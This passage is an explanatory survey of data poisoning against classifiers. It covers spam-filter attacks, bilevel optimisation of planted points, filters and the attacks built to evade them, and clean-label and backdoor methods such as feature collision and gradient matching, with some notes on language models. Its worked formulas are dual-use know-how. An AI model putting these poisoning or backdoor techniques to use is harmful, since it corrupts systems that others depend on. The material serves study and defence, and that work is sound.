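# Data poisoning of classifiers, and defences that demand many supporting training points

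## Training data as a point of attack

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker inserts, removes or alters some of the examples a machine learning system learns from, changing how the finished system behaves without needing access to the system itself. Researchers first tried this in the 2000s on email filters and on software that generates signatures for computer worms, and have since tried it on image recognition, recommendation systems and language models. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey in which industry practitioners feared poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning.

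### Classifiers and decision boundaries

A classifier is a learned rule that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For example, an office door with a camera should open for Ana, the only enrolled employee, and stay shut for everyone else. Its classifier takes a photo as input and labels it "Ana" or "stranger". To build the classifier, the company collects a training set of labelled photos and feeds it to a learning algorithm, which turns these examples into a rule.

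Suppose the software reduces each photo to a single number between 0 and 10, although real systems use hundreds of numbers. Ana's two training photos come out at 2 and 3, and the training photos of two strangers at 8 and 9. One simple learning algorithm gives a new photo the label of the nearest training photo. It therefore labels every photo below 5.5, the midpoint between 3 and 8, "Ana" and every photo above it "stranger". The value 5.5 is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which a classifier switches from one label to another. The boundary is a point here, but it would be a line with two numbers per photo and a many-dimensional surface with hundreds.

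Carl, an intruder, has a face measured at 7, so the door stays shut. If he can get one photo of himself into the training set under the label "Ana", the boundary moves to 7.5, midway between his photo and the stranger's at 8, and the door opens for him. Ana still gets in and the strangers at 8 and 9 still do not, so a routine test on their faces would find no errors. Carl's photo is a poisoned example, one that an attacker has planted or altered. A single one was enough because this algorithm classifies each face using only the nearest training photo.

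### Poisoning and its neighbours

Several other attacks would also get Carl through the door, and papers do not always use distinct names for them. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025) first divides them into those at the training stage, when the algorithm builds the model, and those at the deployment stage, when the model receives new inputs. Poisoning is a training-stage attack.

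Evasion attacks happen at deployment, when the attacker changes the input but not the classifier. Carl might wear something that lowers his reading from 7 to 5, which is below the unchanged boundary of 5.5. NIST gives a real example in which printed eyeglass frames make a face recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else.

Carl could also break into the company's computer and edit the finished model. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and in the toy case he would only have to change 5.5 to 7.5. NIST calls this model poisoning, which is confusing because the training data may be clean. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft security report on coding assistants, lists poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) as separate routes of attack.

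Prompt injection targets systems that follow written instructions, such as language models. The attacker hides a command in a web page or document that the model will read during use, leaving its training data and weights unchanged. The door has no prompt, so it is not vulnerable to this attack.

A backdoor attack is a kind of poisoning that requires action both during training and after it. The poisoned examples teach the model to react to a hidden trigger, and someone must later show the model that trigger.

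### The threat model

Whether a system is safe from poisoning depends on the attacker, whom a threat model describes. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli base their threat model on the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. For poisoning, it helps to divide capability into the kinds of change the attacker can make and the number of changes.

**Goal.** An indiscriminate attack raises the error rate across many inputs. For example, the door might misread so many people that the company switches it off. A targeted attack changes the prediction on one or a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest intact, as Carl's did. A backdoor might open the door to anyone who wears a particular badge. Any accuracy test will show the victim the effects of an indiscriminate attack, but it may not reveal the other two.

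An attacker may be able to insert training examples, delete them, alter their content or flip their labels. Few real attackers can do all four. A spammer, for example, can add messages to a spam filter's training data but cannot decide how recipients label them. In a clean-label attack, every planted example has a label that a human checker would accept, so checking the labels for mistakes does not help.

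**Budget.** The budget is the largest number, or share, of training examples that the attacker can change. The usual way of counting has a consequence that surprises newcomers. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, measure an attack by the symmetric difference between the clean training set and the poisoned one, meaning the examples that appear in one of the two sets and not in the other. If D is the clean set and D′ the poisoned set, the size of the attack is

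|(D \ D′) ∪ (D′ \ D)|

where D \ D′ stands for the examples in D that are missing from D′. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, put the same quantity more plainly: it is the smallest number of insertions and removals that turns one set into the other.

Under this convention, an alteration counts as two. If Carl replaces one of Ana's photos with his own, the old photo leaves the set and a new one enters. Flipping a label also counts as two, because a training example is a photo together with its label, so the pair (photo, "stranger") leaves and the pair (photo, "Ana") enters. A budget of nine therefore covers nine planted photos but only four altered ones. The convention puts all four kinds of change on one scale, and it reflects the fact that an alteration both removes a good example and adds a bad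 one. When Levine and Feizi consider attackers who can only flip labels, however, they count each flip as one, so a reader comparing two budgets has to check the unit first.

The size of a poisoning attack can also seem quite different as a share of the training set than as an absolute number. One per cent sounds small, but one per cent of a billion images is ten million. Conversely, Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, reports that fewer than 300 poisoned files, a tiny fraction of the training data, can mislead a large language model.

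In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the learning algorithm and its settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Most real cases fall between the two. Biggio and Roli doubt that total ignorance is possible, since anyone who knows what a system is for can guess what kind of data it learned from. For example, an attacker can guess that a door that recognises faces learned from photos of faces.

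Researchers often assume that the attacker has full knowledge. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, an influential early paper on a then-standard kind of classifier, acknowledges that knowing the training data is generally unrealistic. It defends the assumption on the grounds that a real attacker could collect similar data as a substitute, and that full knowledge gives a worst-case analysis. This is reasonable for someone designing a system, but the success rate from such a white-box experiment tends to overstate what an ordinary outsider would achieve.

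### How attackers reach training data

Many systems invite people to contribute training data. A spam filter learns from messages that users report, and a door-entry system might learn from photos that employees upload. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish active manipulation, in which outsiders can send samples straight to whoever compiles the data, from passive manipulation, in which they leave corrupted material on the web and wait for a crawler to collect it.

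For a long time, the passive route was more an assumption than a finding. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) checked whether it works in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures afresh. Web domains expire, and whoever buys an expired domain controls what its addresses serve. The researchers calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, for 60 US dollars. This attacker can change the images but not their labels, because the captions are stored in the published list.

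Carlini and colleagues examined ten image collections, three of which consist of faces labelled with names, the kind of data used to train face recognition systems. For each collection, 1,000 dollars would have bought enough lapsed domains to control at least 0.02% of the images, and 0.79% for the most exposed. Older collections were more vulnerable because more of their domains had lapsed. Carlini and colleagues also described a second vulnerability in sites such as Wikipedia that publish periodic snapshots of their text. Moderators usually revert vandalism within minutes, but articles are copied into the snapshot in a predictable order, and an edit made just before an article is copied stays in that snapshot permanently.

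In 2023 they knew of no actual attack of this kind on a web-scale dataset. People have since tried to carry one out. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a project that supplies website owners with faulty computer code to hide in their pages, where AI companies' crawlers will collect it. How much of it ends up in any model is unknown.

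The remaining attacks come from people who handle the data. Companies that need millions of labelled examples often pay outside firms to gather and label them, and a dishonest labeller can flip labels without breaking into any system. An employee with access to the stored data can insert, delete or alter examples as well as flip labels. The members of Poison Fountain reportedly work for large US AI companies, though the project uses public web pages rather than their employers' databases.

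### Spam filters, 2004 to 2008

Bayesian spam filters were an obvious early target because they learn from mail that strangers send. They count how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and classify a new message by its words.

Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, recalls two attacks on the filter POPFile that he presented at the MIT Spam Conference in 2004. In the first, he padded a short spam message with random words, and 0.04% of the padded messages got through. In the second, each message also contained a remote image that signalled when the message had arrived, and a second filter learned from these signals which padding words helped. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past that user's filter. Blocking remote images prevents the second attack. Both attacks are mostly evasion by present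 usage, though people called them poisoning at the time, because the padding changes the message and the attacks do not depend on retraining the victim's filter.

In *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) described an attack on the training itself. They reasoned that if spammers padded their messages with everyday words and recipients filed those messages as spam, the filter would learn to treat everyday words as signs of spam. To test this, they used a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages, and added 100 words from a list of the 1,000 most common English words to the body of every spam message. Precision, the share of messages marked as spam that really are spam, fell from 84.7% to 67.1%, because the filter marked more legitimate messages as spam. It did not let through any more spam than before.

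The experiment favoured the attacker because every spam message carried the padding. Outside a laboratory, all the big spammers would have to cooperate to achieve this. Stern and colleagues pointed out that such cooperation would fail because any spammer who left out the padding would get more mail delivered than the rest. They did not regard the attack as an immediate danger.

Graham-Cumming then tried the opposite attack, making a filter let spam through. He flooded it with spam messages that each contained one random eight-letter word, which reduced the proportion of spam containing any ordinary spam word. The attack worked, but it took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spam messages delivered. This suggested that poisoning was possible but hardly worth the effort.

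*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The attacker can send mail that the victim will later use for training, but cannot forge the message headers or choose the label. The attack messages always enter the training set correctly labelled as spam.

SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam). Leaving aside a small correction for words it has rarely seen, the score is

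s / (s + h)

where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h the share of legitimate messages that do. Take an invented mailbox with 5,000 messages of each kind. The word "surveyor" occurs in ten legitimate messages and in no spam, so it scores 0. Now 101 attack messages arrive, each containing an entire dictionary, and the user files them as spam. The word now occurs in 101 of 5,101 spam messages, or 1.98%, against 0.2% of legitimate ones, and its score jumps to 0.91. A commoner word holds out better. If "meeting" occurs in 200 legitimate messages and 20 spam messages, the same attack moves it only from 0.09 to 0.37, because far more honest messages stand behind it.

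The filter then combines the scores of up to 150 of a message's most telling words into one score. By default it passes a message that scores 0.15 or less, marks it as spam above 0.9, and files anything in between as unsure. If the attack raises the scores of enough ordinary words, legitimate mail scores higher too. With 1% of the training messages under the attacker's control, the best practical version of the attack made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. That version took its words from Usenet discussion groups, whose slang and misspellings make them closer to real email than a dictionary is. Nelson and colleagues caution that the attack messages, though few, were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained over six times as many words as all the original mail together.

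A second version, the focused attack, targets one message that the attacker expects the victim to receive. For example, a contractor who wants a rival's bid to be filtered out might send the victim spam full of the rival's company name, products and staff names. This version relies on the attacker's knowledge of the message instead of on bulk. With 300 attack messages against a mailbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target message changed its classification in 60% of cases, though the experiment used only 20 target messages. The attack may leave no sign in the rest of the victim's mail.

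## Attacks that lower accuracy overall, and filters against them

Nelson and colleagues designed their dictionary attack, which was indiscriminate, by hand, using what they knew of how SpamBayes scores words. Later researchers looked for a general way to build indiscriminate attacks by working out where to put the planted points to cause the most errors for a given classifier and budget. Defenders have mostly tried to find the planted points and delete them before training.

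### How planted points move a boundary

Suppose a classifier's inputs are single numbers, like the face measurements at the office door. It computes the average of each class's training points and assigns each new input to the class with the nearer average. Class A has 100 training points that average 0, and class B's points average 10, so the decision boundary is at 5.

An attacker adds ten points at 30, all labelled A. Class A's values now sum to 300, and its average becomes 300/110, or 2.73. The boundary moves to the midpoint between 2.73 and 10, which is 6.36. Inputs between 5 and 6.36, such as 6, change from B to A. The planted points move the boundary even though the retrained classifier labels them B, since 30 is far over on the B side.

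One point can shift an average by any amount if it is far enough away. Either eight points at 30 or a single point at 203 would flip the prediction for the input at 6.

If the defender rejects every class A point beyond 8, the attacker does best by putting all ten points at exactly 8. Class A's average rises to 80/110, or 0.73, and the boundary moves to 5.36. The input at 6 keeps its label, but an input at 5.2 does not. Flipping the input at 6 now takes 34 planted points instead of eight, so the filter makes the attack harder but still possible.

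The fixed cut-off helped this defender, but defenders usually have to work out what is normal from data that may already contain planted points. If the filter rejects points more than 8 away from the current class average, an attacker can plant fifty points at 12. They pull the average up to 4, so they are exactly 8 away and all pass. The boundary moves to 7, whereas fifty points at a fixed cut-off of 8 would have moved it only to 6.33.

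Replacing the averages with medians limits the damage in another way. The median is the middle value of a sorted list. Suppose class A's clean points are 0.1 apart, running from −4.95 to 4.95, and class B's median is 10. Ten planted points at the top of class A's list move its median up five places, from 0 to 0.5, and the boundary moves to 5.25. The shift is the same whether the planted points are at 30 or at 3 million. The attacker needs 41 planted points to flip the classification of the input at 6, and at least 100 to move the median outside the range of the clean points.

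The filter restricts where an attacker can plant a point, while the median limits a planted point's influence wherever it is. Filtering has been more popular, perhaps because it can be applied before any learning algorithm. The median can only be used where there is a class average to replace, and a neural network doesn't compute one.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

For most classifiers, nobody can read the best position for a planted point off a formula. Researchers therefore write the attack as two nested optimisation problems:

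choose P to maximise L(V, θ\*)

where θ\* is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ)

D is the clean training set, P is the set of planted points, and θ is the set of numbers that define the model. V is a validation set, a separate set of examples the attacker uses to measure the damage. L is the loss, a penalty that grows as the model's answers get worse. The learner solves the inner problem by training on D and P together, and the attacker solves the outer problem by choosing P.

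P affects the loss on V only through training. The attacker therefore has to retrain the model for every candidate point, as Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) point out in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*. Retraining takes one division with class averages, but it quickly requires too much computation with larger models.

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) describes a shortcut for attacking support vector machines. These classifiers separate two classes with a boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between them, subject to a penalty for training points inside the gap or on the wrong side. Only those points and the ones at the edge of the gap determine the boundary. As long as the set of such points stays the same, a tiny shift in one of them moves the boundary smoothly, by an amount the attacker can calculate.

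The attack uses this to improve a planted point little by little, a procedure known as gradient ascent. The attacker copies a training example from one class and gives it the other class's label. The next step is to calculate which small change to the example would raise the loss on V fastest. The attacker makes that change, updates the classifier and repeats the calculation, stopping when the gains become negligible. The loss here is the sum over the validation examples of

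max(0, 1 − y·f(x))

where y is the true label, written as +1 or −1, and f(x) is the classifier's score for the input x. A confident correct answer adds nothing to the sum, and a confident wrong one adds a lot. The procedure can end at a position that is merely better than its surroundings, because the loss has many separate peaks.

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, treating each image as 784 pixel values. The classifier was trained on 100 images to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. The attacker measured damage on another 500 images, and the final test used about 2,000 images per digit. With one ordinary mislabelled image in the training set, the error rate was 2–5%, and optimising that image raised it to 15–20%. In the 7-against-1 case, the planted image began as a 7 labelled "1", and the attack gradually straightened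 its lower stroke until the image looked more like a 1.

These figures come from example runs, and results varied considerably between random choices of training images. One image in 100 is also a larger share than it sounds, and the attacker could set every pixel and choose the label. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because it showed how to calculate a poisoned example instead of guessing one.

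Later work tried to extend the calculation to neural networks. According to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), back-gradient descent made this possible in 2017 by approximating the inner problem instead of solving it, and a later attack called MetaPoison worked at larger scale. The survey also uses the same two levels to describe a targeted attack, except that the attacker tries to lower the loss on a chosen wrong answer.

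Other attackers dropped the inner problem. Beta Poisoning, which Gulciftci and Gursoy study, requires no retraining. It blends several real examples of one class into a very typical-looking member of that class, then adds it to the training data with the other class's label. With enough of these points, no straight boundary can separate the classes. The attack works mainly on classifiers that rely on such a boundary.

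### What filters look for

A filter gives every training point a suspicion score and removes the points with the highest scores. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, examined five common ways of computing the score:

- Distance to the class average, as in the example above.
- Distance along the line that joins the two class averages. This "slab" filter ignores directions in which the classes do not differ.
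- Training loss. The defender trains a preliminary model on all the data and removes the points that it fits worst, since a mislabelled point usually fits badly.
- Distance from the main pattern of the data. A technique called singular value decomposition finds the few directions in which most of the data vary, and the filter removes points that stick out in other directions.
- Distance to the nearest neighbours, which is large for isolated points. A variant checks whether the neighbours have the same label.

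All five filters would remove a careless attacker's points. Ten class A points at 30 are far from the average of class A and fit the model badly. Koh and colleagues found that earlier attacks, which did not account for filtering, failed against these filters.

They then built attacks that accounted for the filter. They added a constraint to the two-level problem, so that the attacker searches only among points that the filter would let through. They also placed the planted points close together. A planted point with others beside it no longer looks isolated, and a large enough clump shifts the preliminary model to fit the planted points better, which lowers their training loss too. Solving the constrained problem exactly takes too much computation, so the paper's three attacks approximate the solution in different ways.

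Planted data amounting to 3% of the training set raised the error rate of a spam filter trained on Enron emails from 3% to 24%. For a classifier that sorts IMDB film reviews into positive and negative, the error rate rose from 12% to 29%. These were white-box attacks on linear classifiers. Still, a defender might reasonably have installed the filters that were meant to remove the planted data, and they failed against attacks designed to evade them.

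### A guarantee about the average

The same three researchers had studied the problem from the defender's side in 2017. They asked how much damage the worst possible attack could do to a learner that removes outliers and then trains on the rest, rather than testing attacks one by one.

Their argument starts from the fact that a loss is never negative. It follows that

loss on clean points ≤ loss on clean points + loss on planted points

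The learner cannot tell clean points from planted ones, but training minimises their total loss, which is the right-hand side. The loss on the clean points cannot exceed the largest value that this minimised total could reach with any planted points that pass the filter. To find that value, a program repeatedly finds the permitted point with the highest loss under the current model, adds it and adjusts the model. This yields an upper bound on the damage and a set of planted points that can be used as a candidate attack. When the attack does nearly as much damage as the bound allows, as it often did, the defender knows that the bound does not greatly overstate the possible damage.

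The guarantee assumes that the training set is large enough for the average loss on clean training points to be close to the average loss on new inputs. It also assumes that genuine outliers in the clean data have little effect on the model, because the filter may delete them along with the planted points. The first assumption is familiar in statistics, but the second is harder to accept where rare cases matter, as with a face unlike most others in the training set.

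The results depended heavily on the data. Even with a simple filter, classifiers separating handwritten 1s from 7s and photos of dogs from photos of fish held up well. On IMDB, however, adding 3% planted data raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. Koh and colleagues reached 29% a year later, which is consistent with the earlier result because 23% was the error rate under the earlier candidate attack, not an upper limit. They left open whether the method could be extended to filters based on training loss.

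The bound also applies only to the average over all inputs. In a test on 10,000 faces, one more mistake raises the error rate by 0.01 percentage points, so the door could still open for Carl even if the bound is very low.

### Filters since 2025

Newer filters can work very well when the defender knows what the attack looks like. Gulciftci and Gursoy noticed that Beta Poisoning produces tight clumps of points near the average of the wrong class, so one of their filters removes points that are unusually close to their neighbours, the reverse of the usual neighbour rule. On MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photos, it identified every planted point without removing any clean ones, but it was designed for this one attack. Attackers who bunch their points together to evade filters against isolated points have a reason to spread them out again if defenders filter against bunching instead.

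Paracha (2025) aimed for wider coverage with SecureLearn, which combines filtering with extra training on altered examples. *A Behaviour-Informed Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning* reports accuracy above 90% across four kinds of classifier and three attacks. But one of the attacks simply assigned wrong labels at random, and one kind of classifier had recall as low as 57% on MNIST.

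Removing nearly all the poisoned examples does not always stop an attack. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) describes a filter for systems that recognise spoken commands, tested on attacks that use a trigger sound such as a clap or a whistle. In most cases it removed over 98% of the poisoned recordings, and it never removed more than 8% of the clean ones. But a few dozen poisoned recordings were enough for the attack to work, and in one test a filter that removed 99% of the poisoned recordings left 54 behind.

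For an attack to succeed, a small group of planted examples has to push the model repeatedly in the same direction. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reasoned in *TraceGuard* that this repetition should leave traces in the data. Their filter for collections of captioned images looks, for example, for a phrase that recurs across pictures with little else in common, and for pictures whose nearest neighbours have quite different captions. It combines six such measurements and removes examples that rank high on several of them. In 19 test configurations, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. It also removed data when nothing had been poisoned.

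### Comparing data with verified examples

Defenders can also give the filter examples they already know to be clean or poisoned. Earlier filters of this type used 100 to 10,000 examples verified as clean. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses far fewer but includes some verified as poisoned. These show what the particular attack looks like, whereas a filter that relies on clean examples has to treat everything unusual as suspect because it has information only about normal data.

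In the standard test on CIFAR-10, the defender has 22 verified images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A neural network, trained beforehand on a different set of photos, turns each image into a list of 256 numbers, and the similarity of two images is a comparison of their lists. Each unverified image i then gets the score

Σ exp(τ·s<sub>ij</sub>)·g<sub>j</sub> / Σ exp(τ·s<sub>ij</sub>)

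where both sums run over the verified images j. The similarity of the two images is s<sub>ij</sub>, at most 1, and g<sub>j</sub> is 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The number τ controls how much more the most similar images count. SAGE removes an image if its score is 0.5 or higher.

With τ at 13, about the value used in some of the tests, an image with similarity 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.6 to all twenty clean ones scores 0.83 and is filtered out. With a similarity of 0.75 to the poisoned examples, it would score 0.41 and be kept.

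Han and colleagues planted 500 poisoned images among CIFAR-10's 50,000, using three targeted clean-label attacks at three strengths each. In every setting, SAGE found at least 480 of them on average. It removed between 769 and 995 images in all, at most 2% of the training set, and in some settings about half of those were clean. The attacks succeeded in 15–100% of trials without a defence and in at most 5% with SAGE. A filter called EPIC, which uses no verified examples, matched that 5% in one setting but discarded about 20,000 images to do so. SAGE lowered accuracy by up to 5 percentage points when the researchers trained the classifier from scratch.

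SAGE was less effective in other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, a benchmark with 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, though the attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%. Four backdoor attacks that had worked about 90% of the time still worked 13–46% of the time. Han and colleagues did not test any indiscriminate attacks, so it is unclear how well SAGE would work against the kind that Biggio and Koh studied.

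SAGE needs two known poisoned images to start from, and finding them may be the hardest part. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of clean-label poisons that altered the image slightly. They argue that a forensic investigation after an incident could supply a few. The defender must also be right about which examples are clean. A single poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made one earlier filter perform worse than chance, and Han and colleagues did not test how SAGE handles such a mistake. The mix of clean examples also matters. When they picked these at random instead of taking two per class, SAGE wrongly removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images.

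### Attackers who expect a filter

Han and colleagues discuss, but did not test, an attacker who knows about SAGE. They point out that this attacker would not know which images the defender will verify. They also concede that the attacker could make the planted images less alike, so that two of them reveal little about the rest. Each image might then contribute less to the attack, but nobody has yet measured how much this would weaken it.

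Tests of other filters suggest what to expect. Li and colleagues gave an attacker complete knowledge of TraceGuard and found cases in which it failed to detect the poison. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a filter for text summarisation systems. The filter looks for training examples with an unusual amount of influence on the model, and it normally found 90.4% of the poisoned examples. When the attacker spread the poison evenly across high- and low-influence examples, the filter found 73.8%, although a separate check on the finished models still flagged every poisoned model.

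An attacker may not need to know which filter is in use. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) studies models that predict a number instead of a label. Its attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence, and accounts for the risk of detection when optimising the attack. The resulting attack got past several defences it was not tailored to.

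*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes something similar for malware detectors, which classify programs as harmful or harmless. The planted files are working programs that resemble ordinary ones in the features the detector uses. The researchers tested several defences, including distance, slab and loss filters that each removed the most suspicious 5% of every class. In most combinations of detector and defence, the attack succeeded about as often as with no defence.

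## Attacks on one prediction and hidden triggers

An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer has no use for other errors and can mostly avoid causing them.

Let F be the classifier that comes out of training on clean data, and F′ the one that comes out when the data contain poisoned examples. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks an input t and a wrong label a in advance. The attack succeeds if

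F′(t) = a, while F′(x) = F(x) for nearly every other input x

In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a photo or an accessory on a face. If T(x) stands for the input x with the trigger added, the attack succeeds if

F′(T(x)) = a for most inputs x, while F′(x) = F(x) for nearly every x without the trigger

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) point out in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that the two attacks require different things of the attacker. A backdoor works on inputs the attacker has never seen, but someone has to add the trigger to the input while the system is in use. A targeted attack without a trigger requires nothing after training, but in most experiments it changes the answer on only one input.

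Accuracy tests can miss both targeted and backdoor attacks. Suppose the office door's classifier gets 9,900 of 10,000 test photos right. After a targeted attack on one photo of Carl, it still gets 9,900 right, or 9,899 if that photo is in the test set. After a backdoor attack, the test computes F′(x) but never F′(T(x)), because the test photos don't contain the trigger. The classifier could therefore be wrong on every photo with the trigger and still score 99%.

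To find a backdoor by testing, the defender would have to guess the trigger, which may not be visible. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), for example, the trigger is the length of the text. On one language model, the attack lowered accuracy only from 91.68% to 91.01%.

### Feature collision

Carl got through the door by planting his own photo under the label "Ana", which anyone checking the photos would have noticed. For a clean-label attack, he needs a photo that a person would call Ana but that the software reads as 7, just as it reads his own face.

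Neural networks make such photos possible. The early layers of an image classifier turn the pixels into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer separates the classes with a straight boundary in the space of those features. Two images can look quite different to a person and have almost the same features. In 2018, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed how to construct a planted image on this principle:

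p = the x that minimises ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

φ(x) is the list of features for the image x, and the double bars measure distance. The target t is the image the attacker wants misclassified, and the base b is an ordinary image from the class the attacker wants t assigned to. The first term is small when the network's features for the planted image nearly match those of the target. The second is small when the pixels have barely changed from the base, so that a person still gives the image the base's label. The number β sets how much visible change the attacker will accept in return for a closer match.

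In the door example, t is Carl's photo, with a reading of 7, and b is a photo of Ana, with a reading of 2. If the attacker leaves Ana's photo unchanged, the first term is (2 − 7)² = 25 and the second is 0. Suppose that altering its pixels by a squared distance of 10 brings the reading to 6.8. With β at 0.1, the total falls to 0.04 + 1 = 1.04, so the altered photo is much better for the attacker. With β at 10, the total would be 100.04, and the attacker would do better to leave the photo unchanged.

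The search starts from the base image. Each round changes the pixels slightly to bring the image's features closer to the target's, then moves the image part of the way back towards the base. The attacker then leaves the final image where the victim will collect it. A human labels it correctly, and training moves the decision boundary until the planted image is on the base class's side. Because the target is next to the planted image in feature space, it tends to end up on the same side.

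### One image or fifty

Shafahi and colleagues first tried this under transfer learning, in which a company takes a network trained by someone else and retrains only its last layer for a new task. Transfer learning is common where labelled data are scarce. It also helps the attacker, because the features stay fixed and the network may be publicly available. The researchers used a classifier that told dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each time planting one image and targeting a different test image.

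The attack made the retrained classifier give the wrong label every time, with a median confidence of 99.6%. The classifier's accuracy on the test images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. An earlier method had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

The perfect score is partly due to the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every image exactly, including the planted one. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that 100% is not generally possible under transfer learning.

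When they retrained all the layers of a small network on CIFAR-10, a single planted image failed. Under transfer learning, the decision boundary had rotated by 23 degrees on average to include the planted image, but with full retraining it hardly moved. Instead, the early layers changed, correcting the flaw in the features that the attack exploited. A planted frog had the features of a frog again, and the airplane it was supposed to affect kept features similar to those of other airplanes.

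To keep the target and the planted images together, the researchers planted 50 images, each made by blending a copy of the target at 30% opacity into a different base image. About 60% of these attacks made the classifier label a chosen bird as a dog. Attacks meant to make it label an airplane as a frog succeeded 53% of the time for randomly chosen airplanes and 70% of the time for those it had been least sure of before the attack. Unusual inputs have fewer similar training images, which makes their labels easier to flip.

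### Attacking a model the attacker has never seen

Feature collision requires the attacker to know the victim's φ, because the planted image and the target may have quite different features in another network. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) avoided this requirement by training substitute networks on similar data and surrounding the target with planted images in feature space, instead of trying to match its features with a single image.

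The idea depends on a property of straight boundaries. Suppose a door has a single cut-off between "Ana" and "stranger". If planted photos with readings of 6 and 8 both end up on Ana's side, then a photo with a reading of 7 must be on that side too. This still holds if the readings shift from one network to another, as long as the target's reading stays between those of the planted photos. With many features, the target has to lie inside a convex polytope, the shape whose corners are the planted images. Zhu and colleagues proved that the target lies inside this shape if and only if every linear classifier that gives all the planted images a certain label also gives the target that label.

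The attack planted five images among the 500 used for retraining the last layer, and used up to 18 substitute networks. It succeeded about half the time or more against most of the victim networks, while feature collision never succeeded more than 50% of the time. When all of the victim's layers were retrained, the basic version almost always failed. A version that surrounded the target at several layers at once succeeded more than 60% of the time if the victim's type of network was among the substitutes, but did poorly on one type that was not among them.

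These early results were fragile. When Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the original experiments, feature collision succeeded 92% of the time and the polytope attack 88%. The rates dropped to 51% and 19% when they used networks trained on randomly flipped and cropped copies of the images, which is standard practice. Some of the supposedly clean images were also too distorted for anyone to label correctly, including one of a cat.

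Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a way to attack networks trained from scratch, called gradient matching. A network learns in small steps. For each training example, the gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights so as to affect the loss fastest. If the attacker could plant the target image under the wrong label, the resulting steps would teach the network the wrong answer directly. The attacker instead makes slight changes to correctly labelled images until they cause steps in nearly the same direction. The quantity to minimise is

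1 − (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖)

where g is the gradient for the target with the wrong label, and h is the sum of the gradients for the planted images with their correct labels. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two. It equals 1 when they point the same way, which brings the whole expression to 0.

The attacker calculates this on one network trained on clean data, and the planted images usually still work when the victim trains a new network from a random starting point. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images altered by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels, the attack succeeded in 90% of runs on a common type of network, compared with 1.25% for feature collision in the same set-up. Random cropping by the victim cut the success rate from 100% to 32.5%, but it rose back to 91% once the attacker included random crops in the calculation.

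Changing 0.05% of the images in ImageNet, a collection of over a million photos, was enough for the attack to succeed 80% of the time. Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model without revealing what kind it is. They tried only one target, and the model ranked the wrong label first in one of five runs and among its top five answers in all of them. Filters did little better than guessing at finding the planted images, because the features of those images were spread out like those of clean ones. Differentially private training, which adds noise to limit the influence of any single example, could bring the success rate below 15%, but only with a loss of more than 20 points of accuracy.

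The networks in these experiments are old, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest. The approach still works on undefended classifiers, as Han and colleagues confirmed in 2026 in their tests of SAGE. Much of the newer research is about language models and triggers.

### How a classifier learns a trigger

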